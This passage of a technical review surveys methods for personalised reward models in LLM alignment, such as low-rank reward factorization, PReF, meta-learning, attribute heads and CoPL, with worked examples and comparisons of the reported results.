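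PAL's best result on text comes from a version of Reddit TLDR with artificial preferences, in which a majority of users always prefer the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. With two prototypes and ten choices from each unseen user, PAL reached 91.6% accuracy on those users, compared with about 55% for an earlier method that treated all new users alike. A split over length alone is about the easiest kind of disagreement to model. On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of real people's choices between generated images, Chen and colleagues found that a single prototype was enough to beat earlier models. They suspect that strict labelling instructions had removed much of the disagreement.

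All three methods reduce a user to one list of weights, whether it comes from five choices or five hundred. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) object in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* that this treats every user's weights as equally certain. They keep LoRe's non-negative weights but derive them from a probability distribution for each user, which narrows as the user makes more choices. Their loss also moves a prediction towards 50% when the reward functions in a user's weighted mix disagree about a pair of answers. For Ana, whose LoRe weights are (0.8, 0.2), the predicted chance of choosing the short answer falls from 71% to 67%.

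They report higher accuracy than LoRe and PAL on PersonalLLM, Reddit TLDR and PRISM. However, the loss's correction is questionable because it depends on how a user's weight is spread across the functions. Someone with firmly balanced tastes gets a more cautious prediction than someone who cares about one thing, even if the model estimates both users' weights equally well.

### What non-negative weights rule out

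A negative weight on a shared function means that the user dislikes what the function rewards. LoRe does not allow negative weights, and Eldagla and colleagues measured the effect of this restriction. They simulated 60 users, each of whom liked some traits of an answer and disliked others, and had them all judge answers from the same pool. The users disagreed about which answer was better on 37% of the distinct answer pairs.

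| Shared functions | Weights | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-negative (LoRe) | 51% |
| 1 | Signed | 89% |
| 2 | Non-negative (LoRe) | 89% |

With one function and only positive weights, every user ranks all answers in the same order, so the model is no better than chance at predicting users who disagree. A negative weight reverses the order. With two functions, LoRe matches models that allow negative weights, because its functions can point in opposite directions, v and −v. A user with weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second has reward (2w − 1)v, which ranks answers in v's order when w > 1/2 and in the reverse order when w < 1/2.

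The same approach works at higher ranks. K + 1 functions with non-negative weights can reproduce K functions with signed weights if the signed weights are bounded, just as a triangle can enclose any bounded region of a plane. Replacing eight functions with signed weights takes nine with non-negative weights, which adds 4,096 shared weights. The sign restriction therefore matters a great deal at K = 1 but much less at the ranks developers would normally use.

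With a single function, a user's weight affects which answer wins only through its sign, not its size. The signed model could therefore only sort users into two groups with opposite preferences, and that was enough to predict 89% of the simulated users' choices. Disagreement among real people is unlikely to be so simple.

One advantage of non-negative weights is that if every shared function scores one answer above another, each user's personal reward does too, however noisy that user's labels are. With signed weights, a few odd choices could reverse a user's ranking, though this seems to be rare when there are plenty of labels. In Eldagla and colleagues' fits to Community Alignment with K = 1, only 13 of 1,000 fitted users had a reversed ranking.

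### Why the individual functions have no fixed meaning

Many different sets of functions make exactly the same predictions, so the mathematics doesn't support treating one of the eight fitted functions as a measure of honesty, for example, and offering users a slider for it.

For example, Ana's reward is 2b + 0.5m and Ben's is 0.5b + 2m, where b is the brevity function and m is the warmth function. The same rewards can be written with the sum and difference of those functions. Ana's is then 1.25(b + m) + 0.75(b − m), and Ben's is 1.25(b + m) − 0.75(b − m). The new pair has no separate function for brevity or warmth, but every score is unchanged, so no amount of preference data would be enough to tell which pair is the real one.

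Eldagla and colleagues explain that developers can apply any invertible K by K matrix to the reward functions and its inverse to the user weights without changing any prediction. Each user's complete reward stays the same, and so does the population direction, the part that all users share. For Ana and Ben, the population direction is 1.25(b + m), and their individual rewards differ from it by plus or minus 0.75(b − m).

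LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. This rules out some combinations of reward functions and weights, but more than one can still produce the same user rewards. For example, if Ana's weights are (0.8, 0.2) and Ben's are (0.2, 0.8), one could instead use Ana's whole reward as the first function and Ben's as the second, with weights (1, 0) for Ana and (0, 1) for Ben, which also meet this requirement.

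*Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) gives conditions under which this kind of decomposition is unique. The functions must form the most compact set that can still produce every user's reward, and the users' weights must be sufficiently spread out. If Ana and Ben were the only users, the most compact set would be their own two rewards, and the fit would not recover the pure brevity function. Recovering it would require data from people who care about little besides brevity.

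Two training runs may produce shared functions that look unrelated yet predict the same choices, so researchers should compare users' complete rewards instead of individual functions. A developer who refits the shared functions must also refit or convert every stored list of user weights, because those weights were fitted to the old functions. To get axes that are easier to interpret, Eldagla and colleagues look for the main directions in which users' rewards differ from the population direction, then rotate those directions.

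### Experiments with reward features

Barreto and colleagues tested whether a model can discover useful features from choices alone. They took about 61,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and replaced the original labels with the choices of simulated raters. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties, such as the answer's length, its share of adverbs, and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the prompt. This allows 2¹³, or 8,192, different raters. A rater always chose the answer with the higher total score, so the labels contained no noise.

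In the main comparison, 60 raters supplied the training labels, and each had a 70% chance of liking any given property. The researchers trained Gemma 1.1 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, to produce 32 features without giving it the list of 13 properties. They then froze the model and fitted 32 weights for each of 500 held-out users.

With ten labelled pairs from each new user, the reward-feature model predicted 70.5% of choices on new pairs, compared with 62.6% for the single-reward baseline. With more varied users, the baseline's accuracy dropped, while a model with 32 or more features lost almost no accuracy. In best-of-N selection, after 30 labelled pairs per user, the reward-feature model chose better answers for held-out users than the baseline did, and its lead grew with the number of candidates.

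Barreto and colleagues also tested whether learning the features requires rater identities. They took the single-reward baseline, which was trained on the same raters' data without distinguishing between them, and refitted its last layer for each new user. Accuracy was 62.9%, practically the same as the 62.6% without personal fitting.

This is probably because a pooled reward model can minimize its loss without separating the properties. If 70% of raters like each property and 30% dislike it, the average weight on every property is 0.4, and the best single score is the sum of all 13. A backbone that learns to predict this sum may never represent the properties separately, and then no reweighting can recover them. When training includes rater identities, separating the properties can reduce the loss because raters combine them differently.

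Besides rater identities, the two models differed in how many weights they had to learn for each user. The refitted baseline had to learn 1,024 from ten examples, while the reward-feature model had 32. This difference may account for some of the gap. A cleaner test would give both models the same number of features.

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) describes a way to get a small set of reward functions without rater identities. The method takes the differences between the embeddings of chosen and rejected answers across a pooled dataset, finds the directions in which these differences vary most, and uses each direction as a reward function. A small set of labels then determines the weights. The backbone needs no further training. However, the directions in which answers vary most may not be the ones on which people disagree. Developers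 who collect their own labels can avoid this risk by recording a rater ID with each label.

Like PersonalLLM's simulated users, these raters give an advantage to any model built on weighted sums. Barreto and colleagues also ran a harder test with existing reward models as users, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM. Each took a turn as the new user while the others served as raters. The researchers first removed every example on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority, so the test concentrated on disputed pairs. With 50 labelled pairs, the reward-feature model matched or beat both the single-reward baseline and its refitted version in most cases. None of these experiments involved individual human users.

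The number of labels from the new user made a large difference in the experiment with 13 properties:

| Labelled pairs from the new user | Accuracy of the reward-feature model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

Most of the improvement came within the first 30 pairs, although the figure for 30 pairs is the least certain, with a margin of about 8 points either way. With five or fewer pairs, the model did worse than the single-reward baseline, which scored 62.6% and requires no labels from the new user.

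## Fitting the weights of a new user from a few comparisons

Once training has produced the shared reward functions, a new user needs only K weights. The system freezes the functions, shows the user a few pairs of answers, and fits the weights that best explain the user's choices. With so few labels, the result depends heavily on the initial weights and how far the labels can move them.

### Logistic regression with a pull towards the population

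For each comparison i, subtract the rejected answer's K shared scores from the chosen answer's K shared scores, and call the resulting list d_i. The new user's weights w are those that minimise

loss = − Σ log σ( w · d_i ) + (λ/2) ‖w − w̄‖².

Here w̄ is the population's weights, for instance the average over seen users, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from them. Without the penalty, this is ordinary logistic regression. Because the functions are fixed, the problem has a single best solution, which a computer finds in a fraction of a second when K = 8.

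Suppose a new user, Carla, has exactly the population's weights from the earlier example, 1.25 for brevity and 1.25 for warmth. She judges five pairs of answers. In each pair, the short answer scores 0.8 higher on brevity and 0.2 lower on warmth, so it leads by 1.25 × 0.8 − 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.75 points, and she has a 68% chance of choosing it. She still has a 19% chance of choosing the long answer in at least three of the five pairs.

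Say she picks it three times. Logistic regression without a penalty reproduces the observed share, gives the short answer a 40% chance and ranks the long answer first. On later pairs of this kind it will be right 32% of the time, compared with 68% for the population's weights. With λ = 1, her weights move only to (0.63, 1.41), and the short answer stays ahead with a 56% chance. If the same three-to-two split continues over more pairs, the labels gradually outweigh the penalty:

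| Pairs judged | Long answer chosen | Predicted chance of the short answer, no penalty | Predicted chance, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 40% | 56% |
| 10 | 6 | 40% | 51% |
| 30 | 18 | 40% | 45% |

The risk of overfitting grows with the number of weights. With eight weights and five reasonably varied comparisons, some set of weights reproduces all five answers, even if the user chose them by coin toss. Two weights can reproduce five coin-toss answers only 31% of the time. With eight weights, the chance of reproducing every coin-toss answer is still 98% for ten comparisons, but falls to 18% for twenty and 0.4% for thirty. When a set of weights reproduces every answer, multiplying those weights by ten improves the fit further, so without a penalty they grow without limit.

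One weakness of the formula is that the distance ‖w − w̄‖ depends on which of many equivalent sets of functions and weights training happened to produce. Eldagla and colleagues give equivalent fits the same penalty by penalising the change in the user's complete reward, ‖V(w − w̄)‖², where V holds the functions' own weights on the embedding.

### How far users spread around the average

The penalty is equivalent to a prior under which users' weights have mean w̄ and variance 1/λ in every direction. Users may agree closely on one trait and differ widely on another, so a better prior would use the spread of weights among seen users.

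*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tested such a prior on students simulated by a language model. In each test, 350 students arrived one after another. Each student asked 24 questions and chose between two answers to each, written in two of six teaching styles. The system fitted seven weights per student, starting from a prior learnt from earlier students. Excess regret measures how far the two displayed answers fell short of the best two available. Learning the prior reduced it by 23–26% compared with learning each student's tastes from scratch.

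The spread mattered, since replacing the learnt prior with a single, tightly defined type of student raised excess regret by 9–30%. Two rival methods learnt only the population's mean. Both did worse than learning from each student alone in one of the three groups of students, though one of them did better than learning alone in the other two. A developer who pulls every user's weights equally hard towards the average can therefore lose some of the benefit of knowing it.

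*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses Bayesian inference to estimate each user's weights, which are non-negative and sum to one. It also estimates how strongly score differences affect each user's choices. Its prior mean gives every reward dimension equal weight. When the shared reward functions are learnt from data, a prior centred on the training users' weights would make better use of what is known about those users.

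### PReF: a better start and better questions

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* introduces a method called PReF, which changes how training begins and which pairs a new user sees.

Fitting the reward functions and user weights together can give different results from different random starts. PReF begins with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, where each entry records which answer the user chose. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, finds K numbers for each user and K for each pair whose products add up to the closest approximation of the table. PReF uses the users' numbers as starting weights and trains the reward functions to reproduce the pairs' numbers from the text. It then adjusts the functions and weights together to fit the choices, with a penalty on large user weights. Without the decomposition, results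 varied much more from run to run, especially for new users.

This first step requires many users to judge the same pairs, which PRISM's participants almost never did. The researchers therefore had a language model choose for the participants, with 50 simulated users judging each pair, so PReF's results on PRISM are for simulated users.

For a new user, PReF picks the pair whose predicted score difference is least certain given the answers so far. The uncertainty of a candidate pair with score differences d is proportional to

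√( dᵀ H⁻¹ d ), where H = β I + Σ p_i (1 − p_i) d_i d_iᵀ.

The sum runs over the pairs the user has already judged, p_i is the predicted chance of the choice, β is the strength of the penalty, and I is the identity matrix. Each answer adds to H in the direction it tested, which lowers the uncertainty about similar pairs.

Carla's five pairs all have differences of (0.8, −0.2). With β = 1, the uncertainty of another such pair is 0.82 before she compares any pairs and about 0.61 after she compares all five. The uncertainty of a pair with differences of (0.2, 0.8) is still 0.82, so PReF would next show her two answers that differ mainly in warmth. If no stored pair covers the most uncertain direction, PReF can generate two answers that do.

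With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The researchers also compared three methods on 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as liking concise and humorous answers:

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Poddar and colleagues' method, which encodes past choices | 78% | 80% | 80% |
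| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The paper's text describes these figures as measuring how well each model separates preferred from rejected responses, while the table's caption calls them win rates. Chance is 50% on either measure. PReF has no advantage at five answers but keeps improving with more.

PReF's penalty is a disadvantage when labels are scarce, because it pulls a new user's weights towards zero instead of towards the population. A user with zero weights has no preferences, so PReF must relearn from each new user even the preferences that nearly everybody shares. In Carla's case, a pull of the same strength towards zero gives the short answer a 45% chance, so the long answer still ranks first.

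The researchers also tested PReF with 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer saw two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF chose the first 15 pairs to learn the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a personalised revision of it. The volunteers preferred the revision 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%), though some chose it almost every time and others were close to indifferent.

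That result is encouraging for functions learnt entirely from simulated users. But like Singh and colleagues in their human test, the researchers did not include answers picked for the average user, so much of the gain may come from preferences that most people share.

### Is it worth choosing the questions?

Other researchers choose questions by similar principles. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), the system represents a new user as a mixture of training users and asks the question expected to give the most information about which of them the new user resembles. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) treats choosing comparisons as an experimental design problem and lets the user pick the best of several options, which can reveal more than a choice between two.

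The benefit of choosing informative questions depends on what the user is doing. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) warns that Bayesian active learning and related methods often need many questions in practice. Puech and colleagues compared a rule that considers what the user's choice would reveal with one that shows the two styles most likely to please. The difference in excess regret was 0.5%, too small to distinguish from chance. Their measure counts the quality of every answer shown, so showing a poor answer increases regret even when the question is informative.

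PReF's selection rule therefore suits a short setup questionnaire, where users expect to see answers they dislike. During ordinary use, developers can learn from comparisons of good answers at little extra cost.

### Meta Reward Modeling: learning where to start

The penalised regression takes the shared functions and the population's weights as given. Cai and colleagues instead train both to adapt to new users. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, treats each user as a task in meta-learning, which trains a model on small samples from many tasks so that it can later learn a new task quickly.

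Training splits each seen user's pairs into 10% support pairs, which play the role of a newcomer's few labels, and 90% query pairs, which test the result. It then repeats two steps:

1. The inner step starts from common weights w_0 and adapts them to one user: w_u = w_0 − α ∇L_u(w_0), where L_u is the Bradley–Terry loss on the support pairs and α is the step size.
2. The outer step measures the loss of w_u on the user's query pairs, then changes w_0 and the shared functions to reduce it, with extra weight on users whose loss remains high.

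The outer gradient passes through the inner step, so if adapting to the support pairs makes predictions on the query pairs worse, the outer step changes the starting weights and functions so that the same adaptation harms those predictions less or improves them. One or a few inner steps from the final w_0 then fit the weights of a new user.

Stopping after one step limits the influence of noisy labels, much as a penalty does. A plain gradient step with α = 0.1 would move Carla's weights from (1.25, 1.25) to (1.14, 1.28) and lower the short answer's chance from 68% to 66%.

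Cai and colleagues removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed on PRISM:

| Version | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| Weights trained independently for each user, without meta-learning | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| One neural network instead of a weighted sum of functions | 63.8% | 63.8% |

Meta-learning made the largest difference, and without it accuracy fell below that of the single-reward baseline. This is good evidence against fitting each user's weights in isolation, but weaker evidence for meta-learning itself, because the comparison did not include the much simpler method of pulling each user's weights towards the population's. A developer should try that method first, since it can be used without changing how the reward functions are trained.

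It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from adapting to individuals. The inner step used a learning rate of 0.001 on PRISM, so it probably changed the weights very little. The outer step improved the starting weights, w_0, and the functions for all users. Testing the model on unseen users with w_0 alone would separate the two effects.

The experiments with different numbers of functions support the same conclusion. Going from one function to two helped slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference. The version with one function is already close to a single reward model. Cai and colleagues use K = 2, which is practical because a few labels then need to determine only two numbers. By contrast, PReF's accuracy on simulated users kept improving up to about six functions. Simulated users with many distinct traits may offer more to learn than PRISM's participants do in a handful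 of conversations.

### Variational reward factorization: weights in one pass

All the methods so far solve a small optimisation problem for each newcomer. Lee and colleagues train a network, called an encoder, to go directly from a user's past choices to the weights. Their variational reward factorization has three stages:

1. For each past choice, the encoder takes the average of the two answers' embeddings and the difference between them. It returns a bell curve in each of 64 dimensions, with a mean for the estimated preference and a variance for its uncertainty.
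2. The method multiplies the curves from all the choices together. In each dimension, the new mean is an average of the old ones weighted by 1/variance, and the new variance is 1 / Σ(1/variance).
3. Each shared reward function has its own set of bell curves. The closer the user's curves are to a function's, in both mean and spread, the more weight that function gets.

Suppose one choice gives a mean of 1 with variance 1, and another gives a mean of 0 with variance 0.25. The precisions are 1 and 4, so the second, clearer choice counts four times as much, and the combined mean and variance are both 0.2.

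This estimate of uncertainty does not account for inconsistency among a user's choices. The combined variance depends on the variances of the separate choices but not on whether their means agree, so two choices that point in opposite directions give the same uncertainty as two that point the same way. The encoder can still assign a high variance to a single choice that is hard to interpret.

Lee and colleagues compared the method with others on a small backbone of 0.6 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy for unseen users in the most varied version of PersonalLLM, who supplied nine labels each, and for PRISM users:

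| Method | PersonalLLM, unseen | PRISM, seen and unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Variational reward factorization | 95.1% | 61.8% |
| Single-reward baseline | 90.5% | 60.1% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 60.0% |
| PReF | 81.1% | not shown here |

PAL, LoRe and PReF fit a new user's weights by gradient steps, and on PersonalLLM all three did worse than ignoring the differences between users. PReF fell the most, from 94.4% on seen users to 81.1% on unseen users. A likely reason is that it pulls the weights towards zero, and it also could not choose its own questions in this test. The encoder avoids most of that loss because it has already learnt from 1,000 seen users what a few choices usually imply about a user.

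On PRISM, the method beats the baseline by 1.7 points and PAL by 1 point. Part of this lead may come from the training loss, which corrects for disagreement between functions. Without that correction, accuracy fell to 58.2%, below the baseline. The loss shapes both the shared functions and the weights, so these results do not show how much the individual weights contributed. The advantage over PAL was largest, at 1.9 points, when users supplied only one comparison, which contains very little information about a person.

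The encoder's clearer advantage is speed. It calculates a user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, while the gradient-based methods take 83–114 milliseconds. These times exclude the backbone's pass over the labelled answers, which all the methods need. On one machine, calculating weights for a million users would take ten minutes with the encoder and roughly a day or more with the other methods. For a single new user, a tenth of a second hardly matters compared with the time it takes to read two answers. The encoder is therefore most useful when a service often recalculates everyone's weights.

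### What to use with no labels, five or thirty

The population's weights are a good starting point for a new user with no labels. On 60 Community Alignment users who were not in the training data, Eldagla and colleagues found that these weights predicted 66.6% of choices, compared with 63.8% for the pretrained reward model they started from.

Before personal weights replace the population's, developers should test the change on people whose choices they already have:

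1. Set aside a few hundred users and fit the shared functions and population weights without them.
2. Treat each of these users as a newcomer, and fit personal weights to 5, 10 and 30 of their choices with several values of λ.
3. Predict the user's remaining choices with the personal weights and with the population's weights.
4. Pick λ on half of the users, then measure the gain on the other half.

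The decision has to rest on data from many users. Ten held-out choices from one person measure accuracy with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, too large to detect a gain of one or two points. With ten choices from each of 200 people, the standard error falls to about 1 point.

Puech and colleagues built a similar check into their system, which uses the learnt prior only while it predicts past users' choices better than learning from each user alone. In a simulated population with no shared structure, using the prior without this check raised excess regret by 13%, and adding the check eliminated that increase. Their threshold was lenient, at half a standard error. Two standard errors would be safer for a reward model that already has good population weights to fall back on.

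With about five labels, the population's weights are the better default for scoring answers, unless the test shows a clear gain from adapting at that number. The user's choices are still worth storing, because they will be useful for fitting later. If the product includes a set-up questionnaire, its five questions are best used on pairs with high uncertainty under PReF's rule. If the test supports early adaptation, the suitable methods are regression with a strong penalty that pulls the user's weights towards the population's, or an encoder if there are enough seen users to train one. Unpenalised regression is never sensible with so few labels.

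With thirty or more labels, the weights should be fitted by penalised regression, using the same λ that worked best in the test. The penalty doesn't need to be weakened by hand, because its influence shrinks as labels accumulate. Thirty labels do not guarantee an improvement, though. In Eldagla and colleagues' experiment with real users, even fifty did not help. If personal weights show no gain at that point, the population's weights should stay in use, and collecting more comparisons from the same users is unlikely to be the best use of the budget.

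The population's weights are a less reliable fallback for people unlike any of the seen users, such as the first users from a new country. A strong pull towards the existing average could suppress differences that these people's labels reveal. Developers should run the same test separately on such a group as soon as it has supplied enough choices, and recalculate w̄ with its members included.

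## Training attribute heads, adapters and expert mixtures

If the embedding leaves out something a user cares about, no head can reward it, even with better starting weights or more labels. A feature that the embedding encodes only weakly is almost as hard to reward, because the head needs a large weight, which also magnifies any unrelated variation in the same direction. For example, if the embeddings of two answers differ by 0.01 in that direction, the head needs a weight of 100 there to score one answer a point higher.

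Barreto and colleagues' refitted baseline probably failed for this reason, as its backbone had been trained on pooled choices. Many frozen backbones in this field are reward models trained on pooled choices, so they carry the same risk.

Sometimes the embedding contains the feature, but in a form that a linear head cannot use. This can happen with a preference for medium-length answers. In such cases, a small neural network on the stored embeddings can help.

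To test whether stored embeddings are good enough, developers can rate a few thousand answers for one quality, such as humour, and fit a linear head, a small network and a LoRA adapter to the same ratings. If the network does as well as the adapter on held-out answers, the embeddings are good enough. The backbone needs to change only if the adapter does clearly better than both. If all three do badly, the ratings may be unreliable or the backbone too small.

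### Attribute heads and ArmoRM

Attribute heads keep the frozen backbone and the linear layer, but each head learns to predict a rating for one named quality instead of learning from which answer somebody chose. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, which has 19 such heads on an 8-billion-parameter backbone.

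The ratings come from eight datasets with about 585,000 rated examples. Five heads cover general qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity, and five more cover GPT-4's ratings for honesty, truthfulness and similar qualities. Another five apply only to computer code, one covers safety, and three rate overall quality. The researchers rescaled all the ratings to run from 0 to 1, then fitted the heads by ordinary least-squares linear regression, which needed only a CPU. For each dataset, they skipped any quality that had no ratings.

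Ratings also preserve information that preference pairs lose. Two answers rated 5 and 1 give the same preference pair as two answers rated 3 and 2.

ArmoRM combines the 19 scores using a gate, a small neural network that takes the prompt's embedding and returns 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. The gate can then put most of the weight on safety for a risky request and on correctness for a maths question. The researchers trained the gate on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss for 10,000 steps on one GPU.

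Most of the heads rewarded long answers, and non-negative weights cannot cancel that bias, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each head's score. They chose the multiple that removed the correlation with verbosity. A plural model should keep the original verbosity score as a separate head, since some users want longer answers.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is agreed to be better, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone. This is evidence that the heads and gate improve a shared score. The result doesn't measure how well ArmoRM handles disagreement between users, because the gate depends only on the prompt and gives every user the same weights for a given prompt.

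The model can represent different users' preferences if each user's own weights replace the gate's. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) simulates varied preferences similarly, by mixing pairs of ArmoRM's outputs. Such a model can capture differences between users only on the qualities its heads score, so two answers with the same 19 scores tie for every user. None of ArmoRM's heads covers humour, warmth or religious outlook. Adding a head for one of these requires new ratings and one more regression, and it works only if the embedding represents that quality.

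In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested how well ArmoRM adapts to new preferences. They used Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a dataset in which which of two answers is better depends on a stated attribute, such as scientific rigour or entertainment value. For each of seven attributes, they updated ArmoRM's gate on 50 examples. Average accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, to 42.9%, and did not change on five attributes.

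The missing names explain only part of this, because results also stayed the same on factual accuracy, which ArmoRM's heads do cover. The update may have been too small to change the gate. On humour, ArmoRM picked the right answer 14% of the time, so it usually preferred the less entertaining one, and reversing its score would have given 86%. Named qualities can therefore predict an unnamed one that is negatively correlated with them, but only if the model allows negative weights. Fitting 19 signed weights with a penalty would have been a fairer test of attribute heads.

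MiCRo, a 2025 successor, does not need named attributes. According to Wang, Mu and colleagues, it learns several scoring heads and a gate from ordinary preference pairs, without attribute ratings, and then adapts the gate to new preferences. Their own sparse mixture builds on MiCRo's design.

### One low-rank structure for everyone's adapters

When the embedding itself is the problem, the weights inside the backbone have to change. A separate LoRA adapter for each user allows this, but it has to learn everything from one person's labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, let users share half of each adapter. For user u, an adapted weight matrix becomes

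Θ_u = Θ + B W_u,

where Θ is the original matrix. With 4,096 by 4,096 matrices and rank 32, B is 4,096 by 32 and the same for all users, while W_u is 32 by 4,096 and belongs to user u. B fixes 32 directions in which the layer's output can change, and W_u determines which inputs produce each change for that user. Placed side by side, the changes for all N users form the matrix B [W_1, …, W_N], whose rank is at most 32 however many users there are.

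The paper's sample-complexity result concerns how many labels each user must supply before language models trained on the learnt rewards come within a given distance of the best achievable reward, averaged over users. For matrices of size d₁ by d₂ and adapter rank k, and leaving out logarithmic factors, that number grows in proportion to

k (d₁/N + d₂).

The users share the labeling needed to learn B, so its term shrinks as N grows. The term for W_u does not shrink. The table compares the W_u term with the corresponding terms for other designs, for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and k = 32. The figures are proportional to the number of labels needed, not label counts.

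| Design | 5 users | 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning for each user | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
| Separate adapter for each user | 262,144 | 262,144 |
| Adapter with a shared half | 157,286 | 131,203 |
| Shared representation with a linear head for each user | 26,246 | 163 |

Sharing half the adapter takes far fewer labels than full fine-tuning, but it at most halves the number that separate adapters need. With 1,000 users, it needs about 800 times as many labels as a shared representation with linear heads, because Liu and colleagues allow users to differ in more ways.

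The result also includes an error that more labels can't remove. This error depends on how much of the users' true differences lies outside the best 32 shared directions, and it is zero only if those directions capture all the differences. The bound for a single user has a similar term, so the model may fit a user's tastes poorly if they depend on a direction that few others need, even when the average error is small.

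Liu and colleagues took the five Reddit TLDR labellers with the most comparisons and used 5,373 training pairs for each. They adapted only the query and key matrices, which control how a model relates the words of a text to one another. On Llama-3 8B, their best version reached 74.65% accuracy, against 73.25% for the strongest earlier method. On the older GPT-J 6B, it reached 66.93%, against 66.13%. With 6,190 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the GPT-J gain may be noise.

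The best versions first trained one adapter on everyone's pooled choices, then gave each user a separate half of the adapter. This is the adapter equivalent of starting from the population's weights. The experiment included no unseen users, and its five users had thousands of labels each, far more than PRISM's median of 19 comparisons.

### CoPL: finding similar users through a graph

With few labels per person, it helps to know which users resemble one another. Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *CoPL*, find out from a graph of who chose what, then use the result to select adapters. The method has three stages:

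1. **Build the graph.** Every user and every answer is a node. A positive edge connects a user to each answer they chose, and a negative edge to each answer they rejected. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each user's embedding from the answers connected to it, and each answer's embedding from its users. Two users who never judged the same answer can still influence each other through a third who overlaps with both. The inner product of the two embeddings gives a score, and training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss.
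2. **Train the reward model on text.** Each adapted matrix gets one LoRA adapter that serves everybody and eight "expert" adapters, all of rank 8. A gate takes the user's embedding and selects one of the eight.
3. **Place new users.** The method finds seen users who chose some of the same answers as the newcomer. It averages their embeddings, giving more weight to those whose predicted preferences best match the newcomer's choices. This requires no gradient steps.

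The main experiments used UltraFeedback variants with 25,993 answer pairs and 10,000 simulated users, who fell into two or four groups with different priorities. The test data included pairs on which the groups agree, unlike Poddar and colleagues' version. The table gives accuracy on new pairs for users seen in training, with a 2-billion-parameter backbone.

| Model | Two groups, 8 labels each | Four groups, 16 labels each |
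|---|---|---|
| Single-reward baseline | 61.8% | 56.2% |
| PAL | 60.0% | 57.0% |
| CoPL | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| CoPL without the graph | 62.1% | 56.8% |
| CoPL without the expert adapters | 62.7% | 62.3% |
| Separate model for each true group, trained on all its labels | 64.5% | 61.5% |

With four groups, CoPL gains 6.4 points over the baseline and matches a model that is given each user's group. Nearly all of that gain comes from the graph. Without the graph's user embeddings, accuracy falls almost to the baseline, whereas replacing the experts with one larger adapter lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. None of these experiments combined the graph's embeddings with linear reward functions on a frozen backbone. That combination would need much less compute and is the obvious thing to try first.

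CoPL was about as accurate for new users as for those seen in training, scoring 61.6% on new users in the four-group version. Fitting a new user's embedding by gradient descent instead gave 59.2%, and using an unweighted average of the neighbours' embeddings gave 59.9%. Choi and colleagues report in the published paper that CoPL also beat earlier personalised reward models on Reddit TLDR and PersonalLLM.

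However, the graph requires different people to label the same pairs. In the four-group version, about 26,000 pairs received 160,000 labels, or about six per pair. PRISM's participants almost never rated the same answers, so a graph of their choices would be mostly disconnected. Community Alignment suits the method better because its participants shared prompts.

CoPL also offers indirect evidence about the limits of the backbone. For pairs already in the graph, the graph model predicted a user's missing choices with 85% accuracy for two groups and 90% for four. It did not need the text, because other members of the same group had labelled the same answers. The text-based reward model was only 62–64% accurate on new pairs, and even the models that knew the true groups did little better, so knowing the user was evidently not the main difficulty. Choi and colleagues suspect that a small backbone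 misses subtle differences between answers, but moving to a 7-billion-parameter backbone raised the group models' accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.3 points. Inconsistent GPT-4 ratings in UltraFeedback could also lower accuracy.

### A sparse mixture of linear experts

Wang, Mu and colleagues return to a frozen backbone and use an expert mixture in which each expert is just a linear head. A router, which works like ArmoRM's gate, turns the prompt into weights π_1(x) to π_K(x), and the score is the weighted sum of the experts' scores. Training minimises

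loss = − Σ log Σ_k π_k(x) σ( r_k(x, chosen answer) − r_k(x, rejected answer) ).

Each expert makes its own prediction for each pair here and receives its own correction. Even so, experts trained this way turned out nearly interchangeable, and the router gave them almost equal weights on every prompt. The researchers added three penalties to make them specialise:

- The sparsity penalty pushes the router to put most of its weight on a few experts for each prompt.
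- The balance penalty pushes it to use all the experts across a batch of prompts.
- The diversity penalty discourages experts whose score differences rise and fall together.

The router needs both the sparsity and balance penalties. It sent every prompt to one expert when trained with only the sparsity penalty, and weighted all five experts equally when trained with only the balance penalty. Developers training such a model should therefore monitor both the router's weights on individual prompts and its average weights across many prompts.

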